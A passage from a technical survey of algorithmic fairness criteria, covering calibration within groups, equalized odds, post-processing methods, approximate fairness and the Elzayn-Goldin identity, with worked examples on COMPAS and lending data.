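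Post-processing does not reliably reduce disparities on new data. It narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap above 20 points. Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla left out the very small groups, and the fifth disappeared when the cutoffs came from data not used to train the model. But post-processing widened the gap in three of four combinations that started with a gap below 5 points, so a court or lender whose rates are already nearly equal may give up utility for a correction that makes those rates less equal.

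Equal rates can also hide a large change in how a lender treats everyone. In Narla's data on consumer loans, the share of borrowers one model flagged as likely to default was originally 2.8 times as high in the lowest income quarter as in the highest. Post-processing lowered the ratio to 0.97 by raising the share flagged from under 4% overall to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted.

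## Keeping calibration and relaxing equalized odds, 2017 to 2020

A court can satisfy equalized odds by adjusting its decisions without changing the score. The agency that supplies the score often has no influence over those decisions, so it must build any fairness condition it wants to guarantee into the score. In 2017 Pleiss and colleagues asked how much of equalized odds a score can satisfy while staying calibrated within groups. In 2020 Reich and Vijaykumar found a way to satisfy more of it by requiring equal error rates only for the decisions that a known cutoff would produce.

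### A line for each group

Pleiss and colleagues extend the two error rates to scores. The generalized false-positive rate (GFPR) is the average score among people who do not have the outcome. The generalized false-negative rate (GFNR) is the average of one minus the score among people who do:

$$\mathrm{GFPR} = E[S \mid Y=0], \qquad \mathrm{GFNR} = E[1-S \mid Y=1].$$

Requiring both to be equal across groups is the same as requiring balance for both classes.

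Calibration ties the two rates together. Among people with a calibrated score $s$, a share $1-s$ do not have the outcome, and each of them adds $s$ to the false-positive total. A share $s$ do have it, and each adds $1-s$ to the false-negative total. Both contributions come to $s(1-s)$ per person, so for a group with base rate $p$

$$(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{GFPR} \;=\; E[S(1-S)] \;=\; p\cdot\mathrm{GFNR}.$$

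For a calibrated score, the middle term also equals the mean squared error. The GFPR is therefore the mean squared error divided by the share of people without the outcome, and the GFNR is the same error divided by the share with it. In the running example, group 1's mean squared error is 0.19 and half its members have the outcome, so both rates are 0.19/0.5 = 0.38. Group 2's mean squared error is 0.17 and 30% of its members have the outcome, so its GFPR is 0.17/0.7 = 0.243 and its GFNR is 0.17/0.3 = 0.567.

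On a graph with the GFPR on the horizontal axis and the GFNR on the vertical axis, all of a group's calibrated scores lie on a line through the origin with slope $(1-p)/p$. The slope is 1 for group 1 and 7/3 for group 2. The perfect score is at the origin, and the score that gives everyone the base rate is at the other end, because no calibrated score has a larger mean squared error. Pleiss and colleagues state in the published version of their paper that this endpoint has a GFPR of $p$ and a GFNR of $1-p$, so group 1's line ends at (0.5, 0.5) and group 2's at (0.3, 0.7).

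Moving along this line raises or lowers both kinds of error together, whereas moving a cutoff reduces one and increases the other. Equalized odds requires the two groups to be at the same point, but their lines meet only at the origin. This is the impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues in graphical form.

### One condition instead of two

Since a calibrated score cannot equalize both rates, Pleiss and colleagues ask for only one equality. They define a cost for each group,

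$$g = a\cdot\mathrm{GFPR} + b\cdot\mathrm{GFNR},$$

where the weights $a$ and $b$ are not negative, are not both zero, and may differ between groups. The scores must be calibrated within groups and have the same cost in both. Setting $b=0$ and $a=1$ gives equal false-positive rates, for instance.

Perfect scores would satisfy every such condition, but since nobody has them, the analysis assumes that each group already has the best calibrated score available. Neither group's cost can then be lowered. The only remaining option is to raise the cost in the group where it is lower, up to the cost of that group's base-rate score. The condition is feasible exactly when the higher of the two current costs does not exceed that limit.

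The table applies this test to four costs in the running example, with the maximum for each group in brackets.

| What must be equal | Group 1 (maximum) | Group 2 (maximum) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFPR | 0.38 (0.50) | 0.243 (0.30) | No: group 2 cannot reach 0.38 |
| GFNR | 0.38 (0.50) | 0.567 (0.70) | No: group 1 cannot reach 0.567 |
| GFPR + GFNR | 0.76 (1) | 0.810 (1) | Yes, by making group 1's score worse |
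| Mean squared error | 0.19 (0.25) | 0.17 (0.21) | Yes, by making group 2's score worse |

The two conditions closest to ProPublica's complaint both fail. Equalizing the sum of the rates is always feasible, because the base-rate score has a sum of $p + (1-p) = 1$ in every group and no calibrated score has a higher sum.

Pleiss and colleagues also state that a calibrated score cannot satisfy two different equal-cost conditions unless it is perfect or the base rates are equal. This holds only for pairs of conditions that still differ once the score is calibrated, such as equal GFPRs and equal GFNRs. For example, the GFPR multiplied by $1-p$ and the GFNR multiplied by $p$ are different costs in general, but for a calibrated score both equal the mean squared error, so any calibrated score that equalizes one also equalizes the other.

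### Withholding information at random

A developer might try to build the equal-cost condition into the training of the model. But constraints on training can destroy calibration even in methods that normally have it, such as logistic regression, and recalibrating the scores afterwards would upset the equal costs. Pleiss and colleagues therefore use post-processing. Their algorithm takes the group with the lower cost, picks a share $\alpha$ of its members at random, and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The share is

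$$\alpha = \frac{\text{the other group's cost} - \text{this group's cost}}{\text{cost of this group's base-rate score} - \text{this group's cost}}.$$

The new score is still calibrated. The chosen people are a random sample of their group, so the base rate is the right probability for them as a whole. The people who keep a score of 0.7 are a random sample of those who had it before, so 70% of them still have the outcome.

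In the running example, equalizing the sum of the two error rates means giving a score of 0.5 to a share (0.810 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or about 21%, of group 1. That is about 12 people who had a score of 0.7 and eight who had 0.2. Group 1's false-positive and false-negative rates both rise from 0.38 to 0.405, while group 2's remain at 0.243 and 0.567, respectively. The sums now match, but the gap in false-positive rates has grown from 0.137 to 0.162, and the gap in false-negative rates has shrunk only from 0.187 to 0.162.

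Nobody in group 2 gains, because no score in that group changes. In group 1, the 12 people whose scores fall benefit, and about nine of them would reoffend. The eight whose scores rise are worse off, and six or seven of them would not reoffend. At a cutoff of 0.5, the court is indifferent between detaining and releasing the people now scored 0.5. Whether it detains or releases them all, it makes about five fewer correct decisions on average, and accuracy falls from 76% to 73.5%.

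Equalizing a different error measure can shift the burden to the other group. Equalizing the mean squared errors requires withholding information from half of group 2 and from no one in group 1.

Pleiss and colleagues object to their own algorithm because it equalizes the costs only by making one group's predictions worse, and because it chooses at random which members of that group are affected. They show that the first problem is unavoidable, because any calibrated score with the required cost lies at the same point on the group's line and so has the same two error rates. Another method might distribute the errors less arbitrarily, but it could not reduce their total. They expect most practitioners to reject withholding information at random in health care or criminal justice, and suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weak version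 of both.

Their proof of optimality covers average scores, but not necessarily the decisions based on them. Suppose a group's high scorers were split evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, and the developer gave them all 0.7. The score would still be calibrated and both generalized error rates would rise, but a court with a cutoff of 0.5 would detain the same people. A developer could therefore sometimes satisfy an equal-cost condition without changing any decision, which would avoid the harm of random withholding but would not help anyone.

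The software toolkit AIF360 includes a version of the algorithm under the name "calibrated equalized odds". The name is misleading, because the method equalizes one cost across groups and generally leaves the two error rates unequal across them.

### Income, heart disease and COMPAS

Pleiss and colleagues tested the relaxation on three datasets and compared it with post-processing for equalized odds, which gives up calibration. They plotted the error rates but did not list the values, so the comparisons below are mostly qualitative.

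The first task was to use 14 facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The groups were women and men, and the condition was equal GFNRs, so that an employer using the predictions would not underestimate one sex's salaries more than the other's. The results are averages over three types of model, and 10% of the data was kept for tuning and post-processing and another 10% for the final test. The condition was feasible, and the scores stayed close to the calibrated lines. But equalizing the false-negative rates made men's predictions worse, widened the gap in false-positive rates and raised the overall error. Post-processing for equalized odds roughly matched both rates but left women with a miscalibrated score.

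The second dataset had medical records of 906 adults in four places and was used to predict heart disease in middle-aged people and in seniors. A missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm. The original scores already had nearly equal weighted error rates for the two age groups, so the algorithm had to change little. This was the only one of the three experiments in which Pleiss and colleagues considered the calibrated relaxation viable.

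The weights of 3 and 1 did not affect that result. The cost in this experiment weighted each type of error by the number of people it affected, and for a calibrated score the totals for missed cases and false alarms are equal. The cost was therefore four times the mean squared error, and any other pair of weights would have led to the same condition. The algorithm equalized the overall quality of prediction for the two age groups, but their rates of missed cases and false alarms could still differ.

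On COMPAS, no calibrated solution could equalize the GFPRs of Black and white defendants. ProPublica's counts show why. Suppose each defendant's score is the rearrest rate for their race and risk category, with medium and high risk combined. Black defendants with no new arrest then have an average score of 0.48. For white defendants with no new arrest, a calibrated score can average at most 0.39, the white base rate. To reach 0.48, the score for white defendants would have to predict worse than giving all of them the base rate, which a calibrated score cannot do.

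A developer can always equalize the sum of the two error rates while keeping calibration, so Pleiss and colleagues go too far when they conclude that calibration is completely incompatible with any error-rate constraint in this case. With the same counts, the sums are 0.92 for Black defendants and 0.91 for white defendants. Withholding the scores of about 13% of white defendants, and using the group's base rate instead, would make the sums equal. But both sums are already close to 1, the value when everyone's score is the base rate, so COMPAS has little information to withhold. Pleiss and colleagues prefer to improve the predictions for Black defendants with more data or more informative facts.

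### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar consider a court or lender that applies one cutoff $t$ to everyone. They require the score to be calibrated within groups and the decisions to have equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because the score need not satisfy balance and the decisions need not satisfy predictive parity.

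A set of decisions can come from a cutoff $t$ on some calibrated score exactly when, in each group, the PPV is at least $t$ and the FOR is below $t$. The condition is necessary because the PPV is the average score of the people flagged, who all score at least $t$, and the FOR is the average score of everyone else, who all score below $t$. It is sufficient because the developer can give each flagged person their group's PPV as a score and everyone else their group's FOR.

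Equal error rates add a second requirement. Let $F$ and $T$ be the common false-positive and true-positive rates, and let $p_L$ and $p_H$ be the lower and higher base rates. With the same error rates in both groups, the PPV is lower where the base rate is lower, and the FOR is higher where the base rate is higher, so each limit has to be checked in only one group:

$$\frac{T}{F} \ge \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-p_L}{p_L}, \qquad \frac{1-F}{1-T} > \frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}.$$

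The point $(F, T)$ must also lie in the overlap of the areas under the two groups' ROC curves, as in the method of Hardt and colleagues. More informative data raises the curves and enlarges the overlap, so it can make an infeasible problem feasible but never the reverse.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the inequalities for the running example become $T \ge \tfrac73 F$ and $T > F$. The most accurate equalized-odds rule from the previous section, with $F = 5/21$ and $T = 5/9$, satisfies both, the first with equality. The table shows a calibrated score that yields this rule.

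| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 40 people with a score of 0.70 | 33 people with a score of 0.50 |
| Released | 60 people with a score of 0.37 | 67 people with a score of 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | 24% | 24% |
| False-negative rate | 44% | 44% |
| PPV | 70% | 50% |
| FOR | 37% | 20% |

In group 1, 40 of the 60 high scorers keep their score of 0.7. The other 20 and the 40 low scorers now all get the same score, the average risk of those 60 people. In group 2, the 20 high scorers and 13 randomly chosen low scorers all get a score of 0.5.

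The court's accuracy is 67.9%, the same as under equalized odds alone, so in this case adding calibration doesn't make the decisions any less accurate. But the score is less informative, with its mean squared error rising from 0.18 to about 0.21. The gap in average score between the two groups' non-reoffenders also grows from 0.14 to 0.18, so the new score is less fair than the old one by the standard that Pleiss and colleagues use for false positives.

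### How the method finds the score

The score in the table is the simplest that works, but usually not the best. Starting from the most accurate score they can estimate, Reich and Vijaykumar first find the error rates that meet the conditions with the least loss of utility. Then, separately for each group, they use a linear program to find the calibrated score with the lowest mean squared error that produces those rates at the cutoff.

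The unknowns in the program are probabilities $T_{ij}$ that a person with old score $s_i$ gets new score $s_j$. If a share $m_i$ of the group had the old score $s_i$, the new score is calibrated when

$$\sum_i T_{ij}\,m_i\,s_i = s_j \sum_i T_{ij}\,m_i \quad \text{for every } j,$$

which means that each new score equals the average old score of the people who receive it. The method can therefore pool people with different risks but never separate people whom the old score treated alike. Random withholding is a special case, in which everyone chosen goes into one pool.

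In group 1, the program would try to put fewer people in the pool. If the 20 released high scorers shared a score just below 0.5 with only 13 or 14 of the low scorers, the court would make the same decisions, and the mean squared error would be about 0.20 instead of 0.21. (This requires adding that score to the list of possible ones.)

### Results for loans and for COMPAS

Reich and Vijaykumar first tried the method on an imagined lender. They used a US government survey to predict whether about 26,000 adults would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in every month of 2016, based on their answers from two years earlier. In the group with at most a high school education, 11% missed a payment, compared with 7% in the other group. The lender considered a bad loan ten times as costly as a wrongly refused one, so it approved only people with at least a 91% chance of paying.

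In this test the method had to equalize only the true-positive rates, the shares of creditworthy people who get a loan. The table gives the results for about 8,000 people whose data was not used in training.

| Score | Lender's loss | Creditworthy people approved: more educated | Less educated | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.072 |
| Calibrated, with equal true-positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.073 |
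| Most accurate without sensitive data | 0.591 | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.077 |

Requiring equal true-positive rates raised the lender's loss by 3%, and adding a calibration requirement did not raise it further. Less educated people who would have repaid gained access to loans, while more educated people who would have repaid lost some access. The false-positive rates still differed (34% for the less educated group and 30% for the more educated group), so the experiment did not test full equalized odds.

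The last row shows a common alternative, leaving sensitive information out of the model. It did worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups. But Reich and Vijaykumar kept only about 800 of the more than 2,000 variables, those on assets, debts, income and employment, so part of the loss may come from dropping useful information that was not sensitive.

Their second test used the COMPAS scores of 6,150 Black and white defendants. They replaced each defendant's score, from 1 to 10, with the rearrest rate among defendants of the same race who had the same score, and used ProPublica's cutoff between low and higher scores. The method removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the score calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues, using largely the same data, had found that they could not equalize even one error rate, because they required equality in the average scores rather than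 in the decisions.

Reich and Vijaykumar give no accuracy figure for COMPAS, but ProPublica's counts allow an estimate. If scores are grouped into only two categories, low and medium-or-high, the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds would move about 15% of Black defendants in the higher category to the lower one and about 19% of white defendants in the lower category to the higher one. The false-positive and false-negative rates would then both be 38% in each group. Accuracy would fall from 65% to 62% overall, by two percentage points for Black defendants and five for white defendants. The false-positive rate would drop from 45% to 38% for Black defendants and rise from 23% to 38% for white defendants. A method that uses all ten scores could be at least as accurate.

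This rule is compatible with a calibrated score at any cutoff between about 0.40 and 0.51. The lower limit is the false omission rate for Black defendants, and the upper limit is the positive predictive value for white defendants.

### The guarantee holds at one cutoff

The running example has a similarly narrow range. If the court's cutoff is above 0.5, it can meet both demands only by releasing everyone. If the cutoff is 0.3 or lower, the court must detain everyone, and between 0.3 and 0.37 there is no solution. Reich and Vijaykumar note that the possibilities shrink in this way whenever one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

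The developer also has to know the cutoff in advance. If a judge applied a cutoff of 0.6 instead of 0.5 to the new scores in the example, the court would detain 40 people from group 1 and nobody from group 2, with false-positive rates of 24% and zero. With a cutoff of 0.3, it would detain everyone in group 1 and a third of group 2. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore call collaboration with the decision-maker crucial, and they extend the method to cutoffs that the developer can only estimate. Knowing or estimating the cutoff may be realistic for a lender with a fixed policy, but a county's judges are unlikely to share one.

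Calibration within groups removes one reason to depart from the plan, since a judge who sees only the score and the defendant's group gains nothing by treating the groups differently. But a judge who also has the case file may be able to use criminal records to distinguish among the 33 people in group 2 with a score of 0.5, of whom 20 have a risk of 0.7 and 13 have a risk of 0.2. The judge could then make more accurate decisions by ignoring the new score, and the error rates would no longer be equal.

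## How nearly the criteria can be met together, 2022 to 2026

If a court regards false-positive rates of 20% and 22% as equal enough, it may be able to come close to satisfying several criteria that it cannot satisfy exactly at once. Starting in 2022, researchers looked for such approximate solutions in real data. In January 2026, Elzayn and Goldin published an equation that adds up the unavoidable violations of the criteria.

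### Five points of tolerance

Matsui Smola and Smola also extend their relation between base rates, errors and balance to scores that are not calibrated. Let $d$ be a group's base rate minus its average score, which is zero if the score is calibrated within the group. With $x$ and $y$ again standing for the average scores of negatives and positives,

$$(p_1-p_2)(x_1+1-y_1) = (d_1-d_2) + p_2\,(y_1-y_2) + (1-p_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

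For the calibrated score in the running example, the balance gaps accounted for all of the left side, 0.152. If the developer subtracts 0.05 from every score in group 1 and adds 0.05 to every score in group 2, the first term on the right becomes 0.10 and the balance gaps account for the remaining 0.052. The gap in average score falls from 0.137 to 0.037 among non-reoffenders and from 0.187 to 0.087 among reoffenders.

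By allowing calibration errors of five points, the developer has removed more than half of the imbalance, but the court's decisions have not changed. The high scores are now 0.65 or 0.75 and the low scores 0.15 or 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.5 detains the same 80 people, and the false-positive rates are still 36% and 8.6%.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, apply the tolerance to decisions instead. They first allow the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and accuracy each to differ between groups by at most $\gamma$, and ask what share of all possible pairs of error rates remains available:

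$$\frac{4\gamma}{|p_1-p_2|} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With a tolerance of five points and base rates of 30% and 50%, 75% of the available pairs qualify. This figure overstates how much freedom there is, because equal accuracy is easy to achieve. A rule that is wrong about 30% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups is 70% accurate in both, whatever the base rates. Half of the available pairs also belong to rules that do no better than chance.

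The conflict appears when PPV replaces accuracy as one of the criteria. Bell and colleagues found no formula for this case, so they counted solutions by computer, using rates in whole percentage points. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions when the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

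These counts cover every possible combination of rates, including ones that a given score cannot produce. The court in the running example can meet the five-point tolerance with its existing score, for instance by detaining only 16 of the 60 high scorers in group 1 and 11 of the 20 in group 2, chosen at random. Both PPVs are then 70%, the true-positive rates are 22% and 26%, and the false-positive rates are 9.6% and 4.7%. But accuracy drops from 76% to 65%, and group 1's false-positive rate is still about twice group 2's.

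### Searching for fair lists in real data

Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments because a fixed margin can hide large differences between small rates. Each group's false-positive rate, false-negative rate and PPV had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. The data came from Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and a large American survey, and provided 32 pairings of an outcome and a way of grouping people. For each pairing, a program searched for a list of people to flag that met all three conditions without lowering the overall PPV, with 30% of those flagged not having the outcome.

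It found suitable lists of every length in 15 cases, of only some lengths in 14, and of no length in three. Bell and colleagues conclude that fairness on several measures is much easier to achieve than researchers had believed.

The program used everyone's true outcome to choose the list. The experiment therefore shows that suitable lists exist, but not that any model could find them from the facts available in advance, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. Fifteen of the 32 cases were also easy, because the groups' base rates differed by less than five percentage points. In six cases the difference was larger than the 12 points in ProPublica's data. Two of these had no solution, and the other four had solutions only for lists up to a certain size, which ranged from 10% to 60% of people depending on the case.

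Short lists generally made the criteria easier to meet together, probably because a short list misses nearly all reoffenders in both groups. If the court detained only five high scorers from group 1 and seven from group 2, both PPVs would be 70%, both false-positive rates would be 3%, and the false-negative rates would be 93% and 84%, a ratio within the permitted range. Measured by true-positive rates, however, a reoffender in group 2 would be more than twice as likely to be detained as one in group 1 (16% against 7%). Bell and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of short lists to the higher PPV that a model has when it flags only the people with the highest scores, but the lists in the experiment had the same PPV at every length.

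A tutoring programme with 12 places has to keep its list short, and the test is still informative there. A court that flagged so few people in order to pass the test would make almost no use of its score.

### Training a model for both criteria

Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, trained models to predict well while keeping down whichever was larger, the violation of sufficiency or of separation. They set no tolerance for either. The table compares this objective with two others on COMPAS data, where the groups' base rates were 53% and 39%. The figures are gaps between the groups in percentage points, averaged over 40 runs.

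| Fairness objective | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true-positive rates | 9.8 | 5.4 | 11 |
| Separation only | 6 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| The larger of the two violations | 9 | 3.7 | 12.2 |

Without a fairness objective, the gap in true-positive rates was about 20 points. Each of the three objectives at least halved it. The differences between them were small, and none brought every gap within five points.

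In a second dataset, an accurate model came close to meeting the criteria together even though the base rates differed widely. Gultchin and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, asked whether each digit was above 4, and coloured the images so that the base rates were 69% for one colour and 29% for the other, a difference almost three times that in the COMPAS data. The model was wrong only about 4% of the time, and the gaps between the colours in both error rates and both predictive values were 3.3 to 4 percentage points.

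Gultchin and colleagues also prove that if a rule nearly satisfies both criteria, then it is almost always right or almost always wrong, or the groups have similar base rates. The theorem does not specify the constants involved, so one cannot use it to calculate how small the gaps on COMPAS could be. (Benger and Ligett have since studied the frontier between sufficiency and separation.)

### Choosing a point between the criteria

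*Beyond Incompatibility* proposes a compromise between the conflicting criteria and points out that the law often requires decision-makers to balance conflicting rights instead of giving one of them absolute priority. Its method, FAIM (Fair Interpolation Method), lets a decision-maker divide a total weight of 1 among calibration, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class.

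FAIM first makes three versions of each group's scores. The calibrated version replaces each score with the outcome rate observed at that score. The second version gives negatives in both groups the same score distribution, and the third does the same for positives. FAIM then combines the three versions using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Because scores lie on a line, this means averaging the versions rank by rank. For example, the person at the 80th percentile of group 1 gets a weighted average of the 80th percentiles of group 1's three versions.

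In a test with invented credit scores, putting all the weight on balance for the negative class did not satisfy that criterion exactly, although the paper states that it does. The false-positive rates went from 87% and 0% to 39% and 2%, whereas identical score distributions among negatives would have made them equal. With mixed weights, there is no guarantee even in theory. All three criteria might get worse, though the paper reports no case of this.

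FAIM changed almost nothing on COMPAS. When the groups were men and women, only people with a score of 5, the lowest score counted as high risk, moved to a different category. The authors advise abandoning the COMPAS model because it is "futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing". Their evidence is weaker than it looks. Predictions are right less than half of the time at a score of 5, as they note, but about half of the people with that score reoffend, so even a good model would do little better there. They also expect at least 90% accuracy at a score of 10, as if the score were a probability, but COMPAS scores are ranks.

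The weights are a legal and moral choice. For small, well-secured loans, where wrongly refusing someone may do more harm than a default, the paper suggests weights of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would repay and 0.15 for balance among those who would default. It argues that such a choice could be defended under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to limit discrimination and to predict accurately but does not explain how to trade one against the other.

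### An equation for the total

The identity of Elzayn and Goldin applies to any score that is calibrated over the whole population, whether or not it is calibrated within each group. Let $G$ be 1 for people in group 1 and 0 for people in group 2. At each score $s$, let $C(s)$ be the outcome rate in group 1 minus that in group 2. For each outcome $y$, let $B(y)$ be the average score in group 1 minus that in group 2. Each gap has a weight $w$, which is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by the two groups' shares of those people. Then

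$$\sum_s w(s)\,C(s) + w(1)\,B(1) + w(0)\,B(0) = \mathrm{MSE}\times\bigl[P(G{=}1\mid Y{=}1)-P(G{=}1\mid Y{=}0)\bigr],$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The bracket measures how much more common group 1 is among people with the outcome than among people without it. It is zero exactly when the base rates are equal.

In the running example, group 1 accounts for 50 of the 80 reoffenders and 50 of the 120 non-reoffenders, so the bracket is 0.625 − 0.4167 = 0.2083. Multiplying this by the mean squared error of 0.18 gives a total of 0.0375. Reoffenders contribute (0.4 × 0.625 × 0.375) × 0.187 = 0.0175, non-reoffenders contribute (0.6 × 0.417 × 0.583) × 0.137 = 0.0200, and miscalibration contributes nothing.

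The proof uses the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance of two variables into the average covariance within categories and the covariance of the category averages. Because $G$ is either 0 or 1, each weighted gap is a covariance with $G$ within one category, times that category's share of the population. The sum over scores, $C$, is therefore $E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G\mid S)]$, and the sum over outcomes, $B$, is $E[\mathrm{Cov}(S,G\mid Y)]$.

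First split the covariance of outcome and group by score. Calibration means that $E[Y\mid S]=S$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G) = C + \mathrm{Cov}(S,\,E[G\mid S]) = C + \mathrm{Cov}(S,G).$$

Then split the covariance of score and group by outcome:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,G) = B + \mathrm{Cov}(E[S\mid Y],\,E[G\mid Y]).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$C + B = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,G) - \mathrm{Cov}(E[S\mid Y],\,E[G\mid Y]).$$

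Let $p$ be the base rate of the whole population, $m_1$ and $m_0$ the average scores of all positives and all negatives, and $D$ the bracket in the identity. Since $Y$ takes only two values, the first covariance is $p(1-p)D$ and the second is $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)D$. Hence

$$C + B = p(1-p)\,(1-m_1+m_0)\,D.$$

For a calibrated score, the factor in front of $D$ is the mean squared error. As shown in the previous section, $(1-p)m_0$ and $p(1-m_1)$ both equal this error, so $1-m_1+m_0$ is the error divided by $p(1-p)$. In the running example, the covariance of outcome and group and the covariance of score and group are both 0.05, and the last covariance is 0.0125. Miscalibration is therefore 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and imbalance is 0.05 − 0.0125 = 0.0375.

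The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly from the identity, which applies because a score calibrated within groups is also calibrated overall. If the score is also balanced for both classes, the left side of the identity is zero, so either the mean squared error is zero (perfect prediction) or the base rates are equal.

Base rates can change, however, when people adjust their behaviour in response to the decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) constructs rules for this setting that satisfy both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when groups face substantially different costs.

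### How accuracy and interventions change the total

For given groups and outcomes, the bracketed term is constant, so the total depends only on the mean squared error. The table applies the identity to four scores for the running example. In the third row, the court makes the most accurate decisions that satisfy equalized odds, and each person's score is the overall reoffending rate among people who got the same decision.

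| Score | Mean squared error | From miscalibration | From positives | From negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.7 or 0.2 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.0175 | 0.0200 | 0.0375 |
| Each group's base rate | 0.230 | 0 | 0.0188 | 0.0292 | 0.0479 |
| Equalized-odds decisions, 0.61 or 0.28 | 0.215 | 0.0448 | 0 | 0 | 0.0448 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.240 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 |

Equalized odds removes the imbalance, but the total violation then consists entirely of miscalibration and is about a fifth larger, because the new score is less accurate. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that an intervention that leaves the error unchanged can only exchange one kind of violation for another, while one that increases the error also increases the total.

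They tested this on COMPAS and three other datasets. First they trained four kinds of model on progressively more of the recorded facts, excluding race on COMPAS, and recalibrated the scores. As the error fell, the total fell almost exactly as predicted. The identity follows from arithmetic, so this result mainly confirms that it still holds closely in practice despite recalibration and sampling error.

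In the second experiment, Elzayn and Goldin ran nine existing fairness methods from the software packages Fairlearn and AIF360. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other, and usually raised the total of the two. In a separate test, adding a penalty on imbalance to a logistic regression had the same effect, and stronger penalties produced larger totals. When the penalty covered only positives, the imbalance among negatives on COMPAS reversed direction.

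The identity also has a version for yes-or-no decisions, in which gaps in PPV and FOR replace miscalibration and gaps in error rates replace imbalance. This version combines the measures used by both sides of the 2016 dispute in one sum. With ProPublica's original counts, the total for COMPAS is 0.0263. The gaps in PPV and FOR, Northpointe's measure, contribute 0.0116, and the gaps in error rates, ProPublica's measure, contribute 0.0147. The error-rate gaps are around 20 percentage points and the gaps in PPV and FOR only four and six, but the identity multiplies the error-rate gaps by 0.30, the difference between the overall PPV and FOR.

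### What the total leaves out

Elzayn and Goldin call the right side of the identity the "total unfairness budget" and conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements for yes-or-no outcomes. The arithmetic is correct, but the name is too strong for what the sum shows.

The terms in the total can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. In the earlier variation, both groups have a base rate of 50% and everyone in group 2 scores 0.5. Group 1's non-reoffenders score 0.12 lower on average than group 2's, and its reoffenders score 0.12 higher. The two terms are −0.015 and 0.015, so the total is zero even though neither class is balanced. The total is therefore only a lower bound on the sum of the violations' absolute values. Better accuracy lowers that bound but may not reduce the violations themselves.

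A particular violation can grow even as accuracy improves. Switching from a score of 0.4 for everyone to the original score lowers the total from 0.05 to 0.0375 but creates all of the imbalance in the running example. Someone who shares ProPublica's view of fairness would consider this change a loss.

Positive terms of different kinds can also indicate unfairness to different groups. On COMPAS, the positive error-rate terms reflect ProPublica's complaint that the tool was too harsh on Black defendants, while the positive predictive-value terms suggest that it was, if anything, too lenient towards them. The sum of the two therefore does not measure unfairness to any particular group.

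The weights come from the proof and have no moral significance, and Elzayn and Goldin do not claim they do. The product of the two groups' shares of the people with a given outcome is 0.25 if each group makes up half, but 0.0475 if one makes up 5%. The same gap in average scores counts about a fifth as much in the second case, even though it is just as large for each member of the minority.

Finally, the identity fails if the score is not calibrated overall. After the developer shifted the two groups' scores by 0.05 in opposite directions, no member of one group had the same score as a member of the other. The miscalibration term was therefore zero, while the imbalance terms fell from 0.0375 to 0.0135 and the mean squared error rose slightly. Recalibrating would restore the original scores and imbalance.

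### Outcomes measured on a scale

If the outcome can take more than two values, the left side of the identity keeps the same form, with one imbalance term for each level of the outcome. But the right side becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(E[G\mid Y],\; Y-E[S\mid Y]\bigr).$$

Whether predictions can satisfy both calibration and balance now depends on whether one group is concentrated at the outcomes where the predictions are too low or too high. This explains why the lender's predictions of 0.75 and 0.25 in the earlier example satisfy both without being perfect. Within each half of the repayment scale, the outcome ranges from 0.25 below the prediction to 0.25 above it, and these errors average zero. The groups' shares are constant within each half, so they have no covariance with the errors, and the total is zero.

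The mean squared error in that example is 0.021. It still limits the total, which cannot exceed the root mean squared error times the standard deviation of group 1's share across outcomes, or 0.058 here. But a more accurate prediction no longer guarantees a smaller total. The total can rise if the improvement mainly reduces errors that had been cancelling others.

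## Whether calibrating a score loses utility, 2018 to 2026

Demographic parity and equalized odds forbid some decisions a court could make, so they can lower but cannot raise the highest utility it can reach. Calibration within groups restricts the score instead. If the developer knows how often people in each group reoffend at each score, recalibration leaves the court at least as well off as before. Recalibration can lower utility if the developer discards information, cannot use group membership or has too few records, or if the court misuses the new score.

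### Why recalibration cannot lower utility

Let $r(s,g)$ be the share of people with score $s$ in group $g$ who reoffend. To recalibrate the score within groups, the developer replaces each $s$ with $r(s,g)$. Let $t$ be the cutoff that fits the court's costs, so that detaining someone instead of releasing them changes expected utility in proportion to their risk minus $t$. If the court detains people with probability $d(s,g)$, its gain over releasing everyone is proportional to the left side of

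$$E\bigl[d(S,G)\,(r(S,G)-t)\bigr] \;\le\; E\bigl[\max(r(S,G)-t,\;0)\bigr].$$

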